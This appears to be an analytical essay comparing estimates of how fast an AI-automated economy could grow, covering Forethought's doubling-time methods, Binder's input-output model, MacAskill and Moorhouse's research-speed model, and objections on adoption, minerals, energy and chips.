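Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast automated capital could copy itself. The first compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. For American manufacturers in 2022, these were $2.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion (the note prints billions by mistake). If the manufacturers had made only buildings and equipment, they could have matched their existing stock in about two years.

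Forethought then adjusts this doubling time. Construction delays and wages, which make up roughly half the cost, lengthen it. Running automated factories day and night shortens it, and so does better management by AI, which Forethought thinks could reduce it by a factor of 2 to 4. The adjusted doubling time is a year or less. Much of the reduction therefore depends on the same productivity gaps as the tenfold estimate.

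The two-year starting point also has errors in both directions. It assumes that new machines sit idle until the whole stock has doubled. If they were used at once, the stock would double in about 17 months, or 21 months if 8% of it wore out each year. But the calculation leaves out the need to expand the power stations, mines and railways that supply the factories.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn enough to buy another one. If a robot cost $100,000 and did the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, it would earn back its cost in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because companies would also need new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would make planning and engineering cheap. However, the robot would earn $240,000 a year only while workers are scarce and there are machines for it to operate,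 so the ten-millionth robot would probably earn much less than the first.

Forethought is less definite about the initial doubling time than "one year" suggests. It concludes its appendix with an estimate of a few years, and notes that output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years.

### How input–output tables give a maximum growth rate

Binder's method covers the whole supply chain. It combines American input–output tables for about 400 industries with data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses and how quickly they wear out.

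The calculation is easiest to see for a single industry that makes everything it needs. Suppose each dollar of its yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement equipment, and requires 75 cents' worth of equipment in place. The remaining 45 cents can go into new equipment. Capacity then grows at a rate of 45/75, or 0.6 a year, and doubles in about 14 months.

With many industries, the same balance has to hold for every product:

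x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry, g is the growth rate, and A, D and B list the materials, replacements and installed equipment needed per dollar of output. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that allows the highest g. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output and construction 20%, compared with 1% and 5% today.

The calculation assumes no new technology beyond AI and robots that can do the work, because every industry keeps its 2017 methods. Only the supply of workers changes. A country that doubled its factories today could not staff them all, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could build robots to staff its new factories, and so could reinvest much more.

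*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the costs and delays one at a time. The doubling times below are converted from its growth rates.

| Added at each step | Round-the-clock shifts with realistic stops | Every machine running 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Minerals and energy cost more to obtain | 12 months | 7 months |
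| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

Data from most other rich countries give similar results. With free labour and present working hours, their economies could double in 1 to 1.8 years. In the earlier calculation, the doubling time lengthens from about 11 months to 18 if robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing power. Binder understates this effect in his later summary, where he writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

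Binder and Forethought both estimate about a year, but their estimates are not independent. Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his method.

These are also long-run rates for an economy with the right mix of industries. After artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, the economy would first need the four years already mentioned to double its energy production. Binder expects the next doubling to take only two. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

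### Construction delays and slow ramps

Delays cost more in a fast-growing economy, because equipment in an unfinished factory could otherwise have been making more equipment. Suppose the growth rate would be r without delays, and new capital starts work τ years after a company pays for it. The growth rate is then

g = r · e^(−gτ)

With r at 0.79 and a delay of half a year, g is 0.59, very close to the full model's result for the same delay. The delay lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 14. *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts the average delay as half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. For its main table, it assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

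But a factory rarely reaches full output as soon as it is built. Willow Run, for example, took two years to ramp up. If slow ramps delayed output by another year on average, g would fall to 0.42 and the doubling time would rise to 20 months. Faster diagnosis that halved this extra delay would cut the doubling time to 17 months. Better thinking could speed up copying even without improving the finished process.

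In the third part, Binder includes separate start-up delays for industries such as chips, but assumes that AI would cut most of them to about a third. That assumption deserves testing against real production ramp-ups, since engineers may still need to run many batches before a line works properly.

### Changing the recipes

Binder considers his estimate of a yearly doubling conservative because it relies on the methods American companies used in 2017, which they chose when workers were expensive. The third part of his series changes those methods without assuming any new inventions. For example, an automated mine needs no canteen, offices or payroll system. Removing such things throughout the economy raises the estimated growth rate from about 0.7 a year to 0.88.

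Bringing average plants closer to the productivity of the best ones adds only a little more, because half of the assumed productivity gain saves labour, which robots have already made cheap. Less durable machines could help more. In an economy that doubles every year, a company gains little from a machine's thirtieth year of service, so it may prefer a cheaper one that wears out sooner. Companies could also use more robots and fewer specialised machines.

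Together, these changes give a growth rate of about 1.3 a year, or a doubling time of six to seven months. The series' overall estimate is four to eight months. The evidence for cheaper machines is especially weak. For a more ambitious version, Claude estimated how far engineers could simplify each type of equipment, without measurements to support its figures.

The same part finds that the maximum rate at which the American economy could copy itself if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. Companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also required more equipment per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might therefore suit a rapidly growing robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. Some process improvements that lower costs today would slow the copying of factories once labour was cheap.

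### Faster improvement of methods

Forethought also estimates how better methods would speed up copying. It assumes that the growth rate doubles whenever robots and other equipment become twice as easy to make. It expects, based on experience curves, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every n doublings, a doubling that starts after k earlier ones takes 2^(−k/n) years. The value of n has a large effect.

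| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for a thousandfold increase | Time by which the formula gives infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| Costs never fall | 10 years | Never |

Physical limits would stop output from becoming infinite. Forethought suggests that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show how fast self-copying matter can multiply in good conditions, but they are little evidence of how soon engineers could build industrial machines that copy themselves as fast.

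The range of one to five doublings may also be optimistic. The wartime learning rates that Lafond and colleagues found after allowing for the passage of time imply 5 to 17 doublings. Costs would also fall over time, regardless of how many robots factories had made. Forethought also acknowledges that power stations or mines could hold back the whole process if they get cheaper more slowly than robots.

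### A century of research in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask how fast AI could advance technology in general. They argue that a century of progress in less than a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. Their model is

Growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent of −2.4 means progress gets harder as technology advances.

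In the model, research effort normally grows 4% a year and technology improves 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow 40% a year to maintain that pace as further progress gets harder. After ten years, effort has increased by a factor of 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620.

The paper conservatively projects that AI research effort would grow fivefold every year for a decade, to about ten million times its starting level. A later passage gives ten billion, which does not match the paper's table. Both figures are far above 620.

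Physical experiments reduce this margin. The paper keeps its exponent of 0.7 for thinking and assumes that physical work does not grow at all. The first jump in cognitive effort then has to be 3.7 times as large, and later growth has to be 43% faster. The total increase comes to about 7,400-fold, which is below the 10,000-fold the paper allows for.

But that allowance holds only if thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If ρ is instead −0.5, as in Jones's model, and the share of thinking is 0.7, unlimited thinking could raise effective research effort at most 11-fold, and progress would be about six times as fast (11^0.75). A century of progress would take at least 16 years, and longer as improvements became harder to find. Once cognitive effort had grown 10,000-fold, another thousandfold increase would add almost nothing.

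The paper considers a milder limit in a note prompted by Trammell. If experiments increasingly have to be run one after another, progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, and the paper says its case "no longer seems clear". By the same formula, a 10,000-fold increase would make it only about eight times as fast.

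MacAskill and Moorhouse support their conclusion by arguing that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing, simulating and analysing experiments. Companies would also have good reason to buy more test equipment, hire more people to run it and later use robots to run it. Both could plausibly raise the limit on the speed-up.

The exponent of 0.75 may also be too low for AI systems if sharing their results lets them duplicate less work than people do. A participant in the Epoch AI discussion says large projects are difficult partly because communication between human brains is slow, which leaves each person with only a faint idea of the whole.

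The paper also argues that technology could advance by a century on average even if some fields barely moved, because mathematics, software and computational biology might advance much further. This argument matters less to factories. The paper predicts less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, so its tenfold figure is probably too high for most manufacturing processes, at least until companies have much more equipment for trials.

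### Slow adoption and tasks left to people

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the main economic effects of capable AI will take decades to arrive. People need time to turn a new AI method into useful products, and organisations then need time to change their work around those products. One of the essay's examples is the slow switch from steam to electricity in factories.

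Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled employees than like cars or trains, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. He also argues that countries that refused robots would fall behind those that allowed them.

This is a good reply to the claim that fast growth is impossible, but it is less useful to a company planning its next ten years. An office worker can start using a chatbot in minutes, whereas a battery plant may need a year to qualify a process change. American plants that used industrial AI became less productive at first, which also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although newer systems might be easier to adopt.

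A related objection is that AI might never automate every task. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that people can learn the task quickly and that adding workers increases output. The second assumption fails if the task is approving a safety-critical chip after a long ageing test, because extra inspectors would not shorten the test.

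### Mines, energy and chips

Mines have to dig poorer ore as output grows, and among the bulk metals this matters most for copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling the economy would lower the grade of the poorest ore in use to about 0.37% copper, compared with an average of 0.5% today. Each tonne of copper would then need 1.4 times as much mining equipment as it does now, or 3.3 times as much if the economy grew to ten times its present size.

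The effect on total growth is small because mining makes up only about 1% of output. More expensive metals reduce the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, and aluminium can replace copper in many electrical uses. These figures cover the extra equipment but not the time needed to find a deposit and get permission to mine it.

Copper could become a more serious problem later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that solar plants supplying 100 times today's energy would need 20 billion tons, about three times its total for reserves and resources, including undiscovered ones. It suggests that companies could extract more from ordinary rock. But continental crust averages only 0.006% copper, and Binder's series cites an estimate that the energy needed to extract copper rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at concentrations below about 0.1%, because the metal no longer forms separate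 mineral grains. Better substitutes therefore seem more promising than mining ordinary rock.

Oil would run short much sooner, because building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that companies can still recover. Further growth would probably require electricity from other sources.

The energy-payback objection is that if a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, an industry growing at 0.7 a year has to spend about 70% of its output on making more panels. In Binder's model, growth is slower when all electricity comes from solar panels with four-hour batteries. At projected 2030 costs, the rate is 0.45 a year, a doubling time of about 18 months. With nuclear power, the doubling time is about 17 months.

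Those rates already include the energy that suppliers use, so the objection implies slower growth but not an end to it. But the model treats solar modules as ordinary electronics, which may understate the energy needed to purify silicon. It also leaves out some of the storage, transmission and backup that a real grid would need.

Chip capacity could be a tighter limit because it depends on a few very specialised machines and production takes a long time to ramp up. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, electronics makes up only about 6% of output and data centres 0.5%, so companies could divert resources into chip plants early. They could also use older kinds of chip where they don't need the newest.

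However, companies may be unable to expand an input quickly even if it accounts for a small share of spending. The model takes each industry's equipment needs from data on about 70 broad groups, so it assumes that a chip plant needs no more equipment per dollar of output than an average electronics maker. A shortage of one type of lithography machine would not appear in such data, but it might delay the first few doublings even if chip plants could keep pace later.

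### The estimates side by side

| Author | Question | Main assumption | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | How much more could people make under AI direction? | Most workers and firms can approach or exceed today's best | About 10 times present output | The factors overlap, and AI may not be able to close most of the gaps |
| Forethought | How fast could automated capital copy itself? | AI directs machines that do all physical work | Doubles in about a year, or a few years in the appendix | Uses rough adjustments and omits suppliers' capital from its first method |
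| Forethought | When would copying speed up? | Robots follow past experience curves | The growth rate doubles after 1 to 5 doublings of robots | Other equipment has to become cheaper too |
| Binder | How fast could a whole automated economy grow? | Full automation with 2017 methods and high reinvestment | Doubles in about a year | Industry averages can hide scarce machines, and ramps may be slow |
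| Third part of the same series | How much faster could it grow with different recipes? | Companies choose existing methods that suit cheap labour | Doubles in 4 to 8 months | Little engineering evidence on cheaper equipment |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | How fast could AI advance technology? | Enough thinking can make up for limited experiments | A century of progress in less than a decade | An average across fields says little about factories |
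| Acemoglu | How much would AI save on existing tasks? | AI stays close to its 2023 abilities | About 1% more GDP after ten years | AI has already advanced well beyond that level |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | How soon will AI change the economy? | Organisations adopt AI at a pace like that of earlier technologies | Decades | AI may help organisations adopt it faster |
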